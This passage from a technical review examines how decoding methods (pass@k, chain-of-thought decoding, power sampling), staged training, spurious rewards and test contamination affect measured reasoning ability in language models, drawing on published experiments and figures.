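To separate reliable success from rare success, Dragoi and colleagues count the problems that a model solves in at least a share $\tau$ of its samples. If $G(\tau)$ is the fraction of problems that meet this standard, then

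$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

With $k=100$, 87% of the weight falls on values of $\tau$ below 2%, so pass@100 mostly measures whether a model succeeds at all. On average over five kinds of mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right in at least a fifth of its samples on 15% of the problems, and in at least four fifths on only 1%.

A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer. At a success rate of 2%, a hundred samples contain about two right answers. Tests can pick out a working program, and a proof checker can pick out a valid proof. Without a checker, people often take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency, but this fails if a wrong answer is more common than the right one. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* measured how well agreement among samples separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where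 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For a pair of 8-billion-parameter models, the figure was 0.95 on familiar kinds of question and 0.87 on unfamiliar ones. When the models reasoned before answering, it fell to 0.92 and 0.81.

### Chain-of-thought decoding

Models now often write out their reasoning because developers train them to. Before this training became common, people usually had to ask for the steps or put worked examples in the prompt. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, found that changing the decoding rule was sometimes enough to get the steps. They gave pre-trained models a bare question, took the ten most probable first tokens, and continued greedily from each.

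One problem was to find the total price of 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that price. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM 2 gave $60 straight away, and several of the other continuations did too. The continuation that began with the tenth most probable token worked through the calculation and reached the right answer, $64.

To choose among the ten answers, Wang and Zhou measured how far the most probable token was ahead of the second at each position in the final answer, and averaged the gaps. The average was 0.994 for $64 and at most 0.058 for the answers of $60. They compared this rule with others on 100 school mathematics problems and on questions about whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year:

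| How PaLM 2's answer was chosen | Mathematics | Birth years |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 44% | 57% |
| Highest total probability among ten | 37% | 55% |
| Highest probability per token among ten | 51% | 57% |
| Largest gap on the final answer | 72% | 95% |

Choosing the answer with the highest total probability was worse than greedy decoding, so a more probable answer is not necessarily a better one. Ordinary sampling did not help much either. Almost all samples began with a direct answer, so they rarely included any reasoning. On the full mathematics test, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral scored 9.9% with greedy decoding, 7.5% with sampling at a temperature of 0.7, 12.9% with a majority vote over ten samples, and 25.1% with chain-of-thought decoding.

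In these cases, decoding also helped the model work out the answer. Once the model has written "1964", it can use that number to choose between "even" and "odd". To answer directly, it has to recall the year and determine whether it is even or odd before writing the first token. The model could already do each step, but it needed to write out the year to combine them reliably. Wang and Zhou found fewer such continuations on complex artificial tasks, where worked examples in the prompt seemed to teach the model a method.

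### Raising whole answers to a power

Another approach starts from a theory about reinforcement learning. On this theory, the training mainly sharpens the base model, which means that it moves probability towards outputs that the model already rates as likely. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, reasoned that if this is true, sampling from a sharpened version of the base model should work about as well. They raise the probability of every whole answer to a power $\alpha$ and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

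$$\pi_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^\alpha}$$

This is easy to confuse with sampling at a temperature of $1/\alpha$, which raises the probability of each next token to the same power. In the two-token example, a power of 2 and a temperature of 0.5 give different results:

| Answer | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Power 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 45% | 40% | 57% |
| ba | 27.5% | 30% | 21% |
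| bb | 27.5% | 30% | 21% |

Low-temperature sampling weights the first tokens a and b by $0.45^2$ and $0.55^2$, so it begins with b 60% of the time. Power sampling weights them by $0.45^2$ and $0.275^2+0.275^2$, so it begins with a 57% of the time. Low temperature makes "ab" less likely than ordinary sampling does, even though "ab" is the most probable answer.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, proved that the two methods differ by a factor for each candidate token. This factor is the sum of the probabilities of all continuations, each raised to the power $\alpha$. After a, the only continuation has probability 1, so the factor is 1. After b, two continuations have probability 0.5 each, so the factor is $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$. Power sampling therefore favours tokens that lead to a few probable continuations over tokens that lead to many improbable ones. Karan and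 Du argue that this helps with reasoning, where a plausible token can commit the model to a line of argument that fails.

Sharpening improves accuracy only when the right answers are the more probable ones. For a single question, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, proved that

$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(1-P)\,(\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}})$$

Here $P$ is the chance of a right answer at the current power, and the two $\mu$ terms are the average log probabilities that the base model gives to right and wrong answers. In the example, raising the power from 1 to 2 increases accuracy from 45% to 57% if "ab" is correct, but lowers it from 27.5% to 21% if "ba" is correct.

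Xiao and colleagues tried five powers on 20 competition mathematics problems and found that the best power varied from problem to problem. Accuracy was 17 points lower with a power of 4 on every problem than with the best power for each. Some of that gap is probably luck, because the highest of five noisy measurements tends to be too high.

### How the sampler works

The sum in the formula for $\pi_\alpha$ covers every possible answer, which is far too many to calculate. Karan and Du therefore used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only has to compare two answers at a time. With a power of 4, their sampler works as follows:

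1. The base model adds up to 192 tokens to the answer, at a temperature of 0.25.
2. The sampler picks a random position in the answer so far, and the model rewrites everything from there on.
3. The sampler compares the old version $x$ with the new version $x'$ and decides whether to keep the new one.
4. After ten rounds of rewriting and comparing, the model adds the next block, until the answer is complete.

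The probability of keeping the new version is

$$A = \min\left\{1,\;\frac{p(x')^\alpha}{p(x)^\alpha}\cdot\frac{q(x\mid x')}{q(x'\mid x)}\right\}$$

where $q(x'\mid x)$ is the chance of producing $x'$ when rewriting $x$. The second fraction corrects for the fact that the model writes some versions more often than others.

Suppose the current answer in the example is "ba", the power is 2, and the model rewrites the whole answer as "ab" using ordinary sampling. The product is $(0.45/0.275)^2\times(0.275/0.45)=1.64$, so the sampler always keeps the new version. For a change from "ab" to "ba", the product is 0.61, so the sampler accepts it 61% of the time. After enough rounds, the frequency of each answer matches its probability under the power distribution.

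The sampler uses no checker, only the base model's probabilities. For answers of average length, it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Karan and Du compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each problem and rewards those that do better than the rest of the group. They trained the models on competition mathematics from the same collection as the MATH500 test. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

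| Method | MATH500 | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and science, and did better on programming. But lowering the temperature, which adds almost no computation, accounts for 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gained on MATH500. Low temperature may help partly because random slips add up in long answers. If each of 600 tokens has a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, 45% of answers will fail.

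The largest difference between power sampling and reinforcement learning is also misleading, because reinforcement learning made that model, Phi-3.5-mini, worse at programming. It scored 21.3% before the training, 13.4% after it, and 73.2% with power sampling.

### Do the samplers reach their target?

Metropolis–Hastings samples from the power distribution if it runs long enough, but ten rounds per block may be far too few. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, ran the algorithm for 400 steps and found that, at high powers, almost every change it accepted made the answer more probable. The algorithm behaved like a search for high-probability answers and then got stuck.

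A similar problem appeared in Power-SMC, a faster sampler that develops many partial answers in parallel and regularly copies the promising ones. In a run with 64 partial answers, a few held so much of the weight within 64 tokens that the group was equivalent to only about eight independent samples. The final answers had just six distinct beginnings. Raising the power from 1.5 to 4 should have changed how probable the final answers were, but it hardly did.

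Ji and colleagues avoid repeated rewriting by trying several continuations of each candidate token, which makes their sampler more than ten times as fast as the original. Talwar and colleagues object that the most probable continuation dominates the average over these trials, and that the method therefore also amounts to picking the most probable option.

If the samplers mainly select probable answers, simpler selection should work about as well. Talwar and colleagues tested best-of-N, which generates several answers at low temperature and keeps the one with the highest average log probability per token. In a variant with resampling, they generated 16 answers in parallel and, after every 64 tokens, replaced them all with copies of the four most probable. They also fine-tuned models to match the power distribution directly, by rewarding answers that the original model rated as probable. These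 are the scores on MATH500:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B base | Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Best-of-N | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Best-of-N with resampling | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuning towards the power distribution | failed | 78.4% | 43.6% |

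Best-of-N with resampling achieved nearly all of Power-SMC's gain, and plain best-of-N achieved most of it on the two Qwen models. These comparisons don't include Karan and Du's original sampler, so the argument that it also works by selection is based on how it behaves.

Fine-tuning towards the target gave the best results for Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, including 41.0% on the science questions, compared with 35.8% for Power-SMC. It worked less well on Phi-3.5-mini, and the Qwen base model collapsed into very short answers. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so short answers tend to be more probable whether or not they are right. The samplers avoided this problem because they never reached their target.

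Talwar and colleagues can measure whether fine-tuning moves a model closer to the power distribution, but not the remaining distance, because that would require the sum over all possible answers. So their results show that getting closer helps only some models, but do not show what an exact match would do.

Better samplers may still be worthwhile. In *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the original sampler's code. A rewritten answer can be shorter than the old one but never longer, which biases the sampler towards short answers. They corrected this and ran several samplers at different powers, letting them exchange answers. This method beat earlier samplers and reinforcement learning in nearly all of their tests. But running several samplers also means examining more candidate answers, so better selection could account for some of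 the gain.

The same question arises with Xiao and colleagues' method, which adjusts the power for each question according to whether the more probable answers are also the ones that samples agree on. It scored 81.4% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 78.5% for reinforcement learning. However, it chooses its final answer by majority vote over several samples, and voting usually improves accuracy at any power.

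### Does greedy decoding hide changes with scale?

*Stochastic CHAOS* argues that a single answer might also hide the scale at which models gain an ability. According to the paper, success rates rise abruptly with scale under sampling, but these transitions disappear under greedy decoding.

The main evidence comes from two classification tasks, in which models labelled English reviews and online comments for sentiment and for sarcasm, with a few solved examples in the prompt. The method the paper calls "best-of-16" takes a majority vote over 16 samples rather than selecting the best one. Most models scored 8 to 22 points higher with this vote than with greedy decoding.

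These gains show that decoding affects scores, but not that it hides a transition. If it did, larger models would gain much more from voting than smaller ones. In Llama 3, voting added 6 points on sentiment and 13 on sarcasm at 8 billion parameters, and 5 and 10 at 70 billion. In Gemma 2, going from 9 to 27 billion parameters raised the gain on sentiment from 14 points to 17 but lowered the gain on sarcasm from 17 to 10. In three of these four comparisons, scores improved more with size under greedy decoding than under voting.

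The size of the gains also needs explaining. If every answer were a single token, a vote over many samples would usually pick the same token as greedy decoding. Voting can do better when a label has several wordings. Suppose "positive" has a probability of 0.4, while "negative" and "it is negative" have 0.3 each. Greedy decoding outputs "positive", but most samples mean negative, so a vote over labels would usually pick negative. This may have happened in these tests, in which case the gain would come partly from how the models phrased their answers. The paper's graph of accuracy against the number of samples is also labelled "Placeholder", so its curves are not reliable evidence.

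*Stochastic CHAOS* also tests summaries that must follow instructions about length, content and style. It generates eight summaries and selects one using the same scores that define success, so an improvement is almost guaranteed. Success rose from 48% to 64% for Llama 3 and from 30% to 35% for Phi-2, a smaller model. Llama 3's larger gain fits the idea that stronger models have more hidden ability. But the exact figures are doubtful, because the largest gains are given as 10 to 13 points in the paper's text, while its table includes gains of 16 and 19.

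Wang and Zhou provide better evidence that greedy decoding can hide the benefit of scale. When they asked PaLM 2 models of different sizes about birth years, greedy accuracy stayed flat with size, but the larger models were almost always right with chain-of-thought decoding. This is only one simple task, and it doesn't establish that the hidden improvement was abrupt. Greedy decoding can also exaggerate a small change in probabilities, when that change makes the right token the most likely one.

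### What must already be in the model

Choosing among $k$ samples can multiply the success rate $p$ on a question by at most $k$, because $1-(1-p)^k$ is never more than $kp$. With a perfect checker, 16 samples raise a success rate of 2% to 28%. They raise a rate of 0.001%, about what Hu and colleagues measured in some small models, to only 0.016%. If a larger model solves the same problem half the time, choosing among 16 samples can't explain the gap.

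Even a success rate of 2% can require a lot of learning. A model that assigned equal probability to each of 65,536 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in $10^{48}$ attempts. Much of the improvement over this comes from learning what an answer looks like, so random guesses in the right format are a fairer comparison. A random four-digit guess would match a four-digit sum once in 9,000 attempts, so a model that gets the sum right 2% of the time does 180 times better. No decoding rule can supply this advantage, because it comes from the probabilities the model learned in training.

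Writing out intermediate steps can overcome the limit on selection because it changes $p$ itself. A model that can only guess whether a person's birth year is even may answer almost perfectly after writing the year down. But it must still have learned to give a high probability to "1964" after the person's name, and to "even" after "1964".

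## What earlier training stages prepare for later ones

Several stages of training shape the probabilities that a decoding rule uses, and an ability may become visible only after a later stage than the one in which the model learned it. Suppose a base model was pre-trained on a lot of chemistry text but responds to a multiple-choice question by writing another question. Developers fine-tune it on multiple-choice questions about history, and its chemistry score rises from 25% to 60%. The fine-tuning contained no chemistry, so the facts must have come from pre-training, even though the ability to answer chemistry questions looks new.

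### What each stage changes

Pre-training, mid-training and supervised fine-tuning have nearly the same objective, which is to lower the loss on the next token. In fine-tuning, developers usually count only the tokens of the example answer $y$, and not those of the prompt $x$:

$$L = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The main difference between the stages is the data:

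| Stage | Data | Typical scale |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Broad text, mostly from the web | Trillions of tokens |
| Mid-training | Selected text, often of higher quality or written as instructions with answers | A small fraction of pre-training |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts paired with good answers | A thousand to several hundred thousand examples |

The Qwen models were pre-trained on up to 36 trillion tokens, according to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A fine-tuning set of 30 million tokens is about a millionth of that size, so it can't contain much of what the model knows. But it can change how the model responds, because all of its examples push the model in a similar direction.

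A model can also learn a fact well before it can give that fact in a particular format. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when different ways of asking for facts began to work during training. Completing a sentence worked from about step 70,000 and multiple choice from step 99,000. Judging whether a statement was true worked only in a later stage of training, which used long texts.

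### Giving every model the same preparation

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) examined how much this kind of preparation affects benchmark scores. They use "training on the test task" to mean using knowledge of a test's form during training, for instance by adding question-and-answer data to pre-training. They distinguish this from training on the test questions themselves and don't consider it cheating.

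They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on the MMLU exam and the GSM8K mathematics problems. They described accuracy $A$ as flat up to some amount of pre-training compute and rising after that:

$$A = \alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta\, n + r$$

Here $C$ is compute, $c_e$ is the point where scores begin to rise, and $r$ is the score from guessing. The variable $n$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

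The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on both tests. Older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, presumably because newer ones had already seen similar material.

On MMLU, the newer models seem to have been better at multiple choice without necessarily knowing more. Their advantage almost disappeared, with no fine-tuning, when the researchers used a cloze test. In this test, the model doesn't see a list of options, and its answer is scored by comparing the probabilities it gives to the text of each option. On two other benchmarks, the newer models had almost no advantage under cloze scoring but led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice.

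The fine-tuning also changed where the jump occurred. These are the MMLU results for the older models:

| Fine-tuning questions | Compute at which scores begin to rise (operations) | Variation explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.3\times10^{22}$ | 63% |
| 6,400 | $5.6\times10^{21}$ | 80% |
| 16,000 | $1.1\times10^{21}$ | 91% |
| 64,000 | $5.6\times10^{20}$ | 95% |

With 64,000 questions, the rise began at about 1/23 of the original compute, which is roughly the difference between the Pythia models with 6.9 billion and 410 million parameters. Switching to the Brier score had not removed the jump, so preparation explains something about it that the choice of metric does not.

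These results are relevant to the threshold in exam scores that Du and colleagues found at a loss of about 2.2. The test format probably explains a good part of that threshold, since MMLU scores rose more smoothly under cloze scoring, although a reading test in a similar format showed no such threshold.

Even so, fine-tuning moved the threshold but did not eliminate it, and the smallest models still scored near chance. In one version of the abstract, emergence is said to "largely vanish" after the adjustment, but the conference version's description of a gradual disappearance fits the data better.

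The evidence on mathematics is harder to interpret. The fine-tuning used 600,000 problems, 80 times as many as the 7,500 in GSM8K's own training set. That is enough to teach a good deal of mathematics, so the improvement doesn't show that the older models already had the skill.

### Forecasting an ability by fine-tuning smaller models

If fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models, it might help predict when the ability will appear without fine-tuning. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tested this with checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open family with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They described the score in terms of the pre-training loss $L$:

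$$\text{score} = A\,\max(E - L,\ 0) + B$$

The score stays at chance level, $B$, until the loss falls to $E$. If $E$ is 1.8 with ordinary prompting and 2.0 after fine-tuning, a model with a loss of 1.9 scores at chance when prompted but above chance once fine-tuned.

The more examples the researchers used, the further the threshold moved towards weaker models. They described this with

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

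where $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples and $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are fitted constants. To predict the threshold under ordinary prompting, they set $D$ to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt.

They fitted the formula to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, which were at or close to chance when prompted, and compared its predictions with the results of the larger models. On all four benchmarks, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss. When they left out the later checkpoints, they could predict the threshold for MMLU and GSM8K from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. For a test of common sense and one of grammar, they needed about half.

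This is a better test than explaining a jump after the fact, although the larger models already existed. The researchers also compared several formulas on the same four benchmarks, so their preferred one may look more accurate than it would be on a new task.

Snell and colleagues made one real forecast, for a hard set of programming problems called APPS. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. They predicted that scores would begin to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this because Meta never released a larger LLaMA 2 model.

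Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change that more pre-training would eventually have produced or reveals an ability the model already has, but their forecast works the same way in either case.

### Does fine-tuning on few examples teach only style?

*LIMA* (2023) takes the second view. It proposes the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for the later training. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. The prompts were diverse, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant.

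Lin and colleagues went further in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* with URIAL, a method that uses a well-designed prompt and no fine-tuning. Other supporters point out that updating only a few model parameters can be enough. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that these arguments rely on different measures, since a change can need few examples but updates to many parameters.

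Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, object that the supporting tests mostly judged how well models chat. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the 1,000 LIMA examples, and separately on 1,000 examples of each task they wanted to test:

| Fine-tuning data | School mathematics | Questions needing several steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 LIMA examples | 14.7% | 21% |
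| 1,000 examples of the task | 46.5% | 36% |

When GPT-4o judged the same mathematics answers, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answer 84% of the time and the other model's less than 1% of the time. A judge's preferences, if based mainly on style, could therefore support the hypothesis even when the model gets most of the problems wrong.

Accuracy also kept rising as a power of the number of examples. Formatting errors mostly stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. Raghavendra and colleagues found that total mistakes tracked reasoning errors more closely than formatting errors, with $r^2$ values of 0.98 and 0.93 on mathematics. But that comparison used only four versions of the model, so the difference means little.

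Raghavendra and colleagues' results refute the claim that a few fine-tuning examples are always enough. The results are weaker evidence that fine-tuning creates reasoning ability, because a model might need thousands of examples to use an existing skill reliably. The researchers allow for this possibility, writing that models may improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively".

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* measures how long a program must be to reach a given score with the model's help. A long program means that much of the ability is still missing or hard to reach. In tests on SmolLM3 and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, post-trained models needed far shorter programs than pre-trained ones to reach the same strong performance. On this measure, post-training mainly makes good performance easier to reach.

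The type of training also doesn't determine whether a model gains a new ability or draws on one it already has. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that fine-tuning on good enough example answers can teach a model something it would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning may only amplify what it already does. In experiments with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) found that minimal fine-tuning was enough to teach the form of an answer, and that reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning.

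### A controlled study of the stages

To find out what each training stage contributes, researchers need to know exactly what data the earlier stages used. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) made sure of this by training models with 100 million parameters entirely on artificial problems.

Each problem begins as a graph of quantities that depend on one another, and the number of arithmetic operations sets the problem's difficulty. A program then turns the graph into a story. The same graph can become a question about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, so the researchers could vary the reasoning and the setting separately. An answer counted as correct only if every step and the final result were right.

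In one study, researchers pre-trained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems in the same range made correct answers more frequent but didn't let the model solve more of the problems within 128 attempts. Training on slightly harder problems, with 11 to 14 operations, let it solve problems it couldn't before, including ones with 15 to 20 operations.

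Zhang and colleagues then measured how much exposure to a new setting the model needed in pre-training to carry its skills over to it. The model was pre-trained on problems of all lengths in one setting, but in a second setting it was given either no problems or only the simplest ones, with two operations. Reinforcement learning then used 200,000 problems of up to 20 operations, split evenly between the two settings. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, the model failed to carry its skills over. When it made up 1%, the model could solve even 20-operation problems in that setting.

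So a small share of simple material in pre-training can determine whether a much harder skill appears after reinforcement learning. A tester who saw only the final models would find that one had the full skill and another lacked it, even though both had the same reinforcement learning. But 1% of 10 billion tokens is still 100 million tokens. It is unclear whether the share or the absolute amount matters, so a large model trained on trillions of tokens might need a much smaller share.

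In another experiment, the researchers divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. They counted each reinforcement-learning problem, with six sampled answers, as about 20,000 tokens of ordinary training. Mid-training followed by a little reinforcement learning gave the best first-try accuracy on problems of that length. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, using most of the compute for reinforcement learning worked better, but a combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points.

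Mid-training had an advantage in this comparison because it showed the model full solutions, while reinforcement learning only rewarded answers the model found itself. The comparison is still realistic, because developers use the two stages this way. It is unclear whether the same proportions hold for large models. Zhang and colleagues cite one encouraging result, in which Llama models mid-trained on structured reasoning did about as well after reinforcement learning as stronger Qwen models.

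### Rewards that contain no information

An experiment with useless rewards shows the difference between Llama and Qwen especially clearly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards normally favours answers that a program has marked as correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced those marks with others and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

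| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing, with rewards given at random | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model's improvement must come from something it had learned earlier. The same rewards usually did nothing for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse.

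Random rewards can still change a model, because GRPO, the training method, limits how far an update can move a token's probability. In Wu and colleagues' example, the limit is 20%. Once a token's probability falls below 80% of its old value or rises above 120%, only rewards that push it back toward that value have any effect. For a token that starts at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and they balance. For one that starts at 0.85, they are 0.68 and 1.02. Because no probability can exceed 1, the upper limit never applies, and random rewards tend to make the token more likely. Shao and colleagues give the same explanation, and in the 2026 revision of their paper they write that the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

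One habit that became more common was writing Python code as part of the reasoning, without running it. At first, 65% of the model's answers contained code, and 61% of those were correct, compared with 28% of answers without code. After training, more than 90% contained code. This change can explain only part of the gain from random rewards. If every answer had used code with unchanged accuracy, the score would have risen to 61%, an increase only about half as large as the actual one.

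### Test problems in the earlier data

Wu and colleagues propose that the model had already seen the test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked how often they reproduced the rest word for word:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024, a mathematics competition | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

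From these fragments, the Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems, including some it could not have solved without knowing the missing text. This is very strong evidence that many of the problems were in its training data, but it doesn't yet show that their presence there caused the gains from random rewards.

To test that, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's results, eventually beyond its best of 16 attempts before training. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement. However, besides being new, these problems differ from MATH-500 in requiring long decimal calculations, and the researchers gave partial credit for answers close to the right one. Habits that help with competition problems might not help here, even if no test problem had leaked.

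The two AIME competitions are a fairer comparison because they are the same kind of exam. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards added about 10 points on the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, which were written after the model's training data ended, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. This is what we would expect from contamination, but each exam has only 30 problems, so a 10-point gain is about three problems.

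Formatting also explains some of the gain from reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better on MATH-500 without the standard chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the answer begins. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score the model already had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu therefore argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a well-prompted base model before anyone credits it with better reasoning.

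Researchers still dispute how much memorised problems, coding habits and formatting each contribute to the improvement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studies random rewards on training problems presumed to be new to Qwen, and links their effect to how concentrated the model's probabilities become. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers that retrieve memorised answers, but it assumes part of what it sets out to show, because it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards. All of these explanations attribute the improvement to what the model learned before the reinforcement learning.

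### What undisclosed training data prevent anyone from checking

Researchers who have the training data can search it for test items, as OpenAI did for GPT-3's addition problems. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports a more thorough check, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items for similar meaning as well as identical wording. But such a check covers only the stage whose data the researchers have. If they started from someone else's base model, the test items could still be in that model's pre-training text.

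Most developers don't publish that text, so outsiders have to infer its contents from the model's behaviour. Completing a problem word for word can show that a model memorised it, but failing to do so doesn't show that the problem was absent. Reworded copies are even harder to detect. According to work on *soft contamination*, they can raise scores even on test questions that have no copy in the training data, because the model gets better at that kind of question.

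Outsiders also can't measure how much relevant training a model has had. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had to infer from the effects of fine-tuning that newer models had trained more on the test task. In the controlled study, whether reinforcement learning worked depended on whether relevant data made up 0.1% or 1% of pre-training, which nobody could have discovered by testing only the finished model. OLMo is an exception because its training data are public, and Shao and colleagues included it partly so that later researchers could trace the origins of its reasoning patterns.

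## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

Random rewards improved one Qwen model's mathematics score by drawing on what it had learned earlier, so a higher score after reinforcement learning doesn't prove that the rewards taught the model anything. Correct rewards might do more, either by teaching a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before or by making it succeed more often on problems it already solved sometimes. Researchers have good evidence for both, and they disagree partly because of how they measure the difference.

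### How a reward changes the probabilities

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model samples several answers to a problem and a program checks each one. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. GRPO, the method in most of these experiments, compares each reward with the average for the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Apart from limits on the size of each change, the training step is

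$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\sum_i A_i\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where $x$ is the problem and $y_i$ is answer $i$. Answers with a positive $A_i$ become more probable and the others become less probable. If two of eight answers are right, each right one gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every $A_i$ is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rewards for that problem then have no effect on the parameters. This happens often with hard problems. A model that succeeds 2% of the time gets at least one right answer in 15% of groups of eight. At a success rate of one in 100,000, only about one group in 12,500 contains a right answer.

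Reinforcement learning can't reward an answer that the model never samples. But the model uses the same parameters for all problems, so rewards on easier problems can make a correct answer to a harder one more likely. The dispute is largely about how much the model can learn in this indirect way.

### Base models with hundreds of attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the chance of at least one right answer in $k$ attempts. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The reinforcement-learning versions did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark,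 the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

The curves would cross if, for example, a base model solved each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raised one success rate to 80% and lowered the other to zero. Average accuracy would rise from 5% to 40%, but with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one. Yue and colleagues saw a similar pattern during training. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share that the model could solve in 256 attempts fell.

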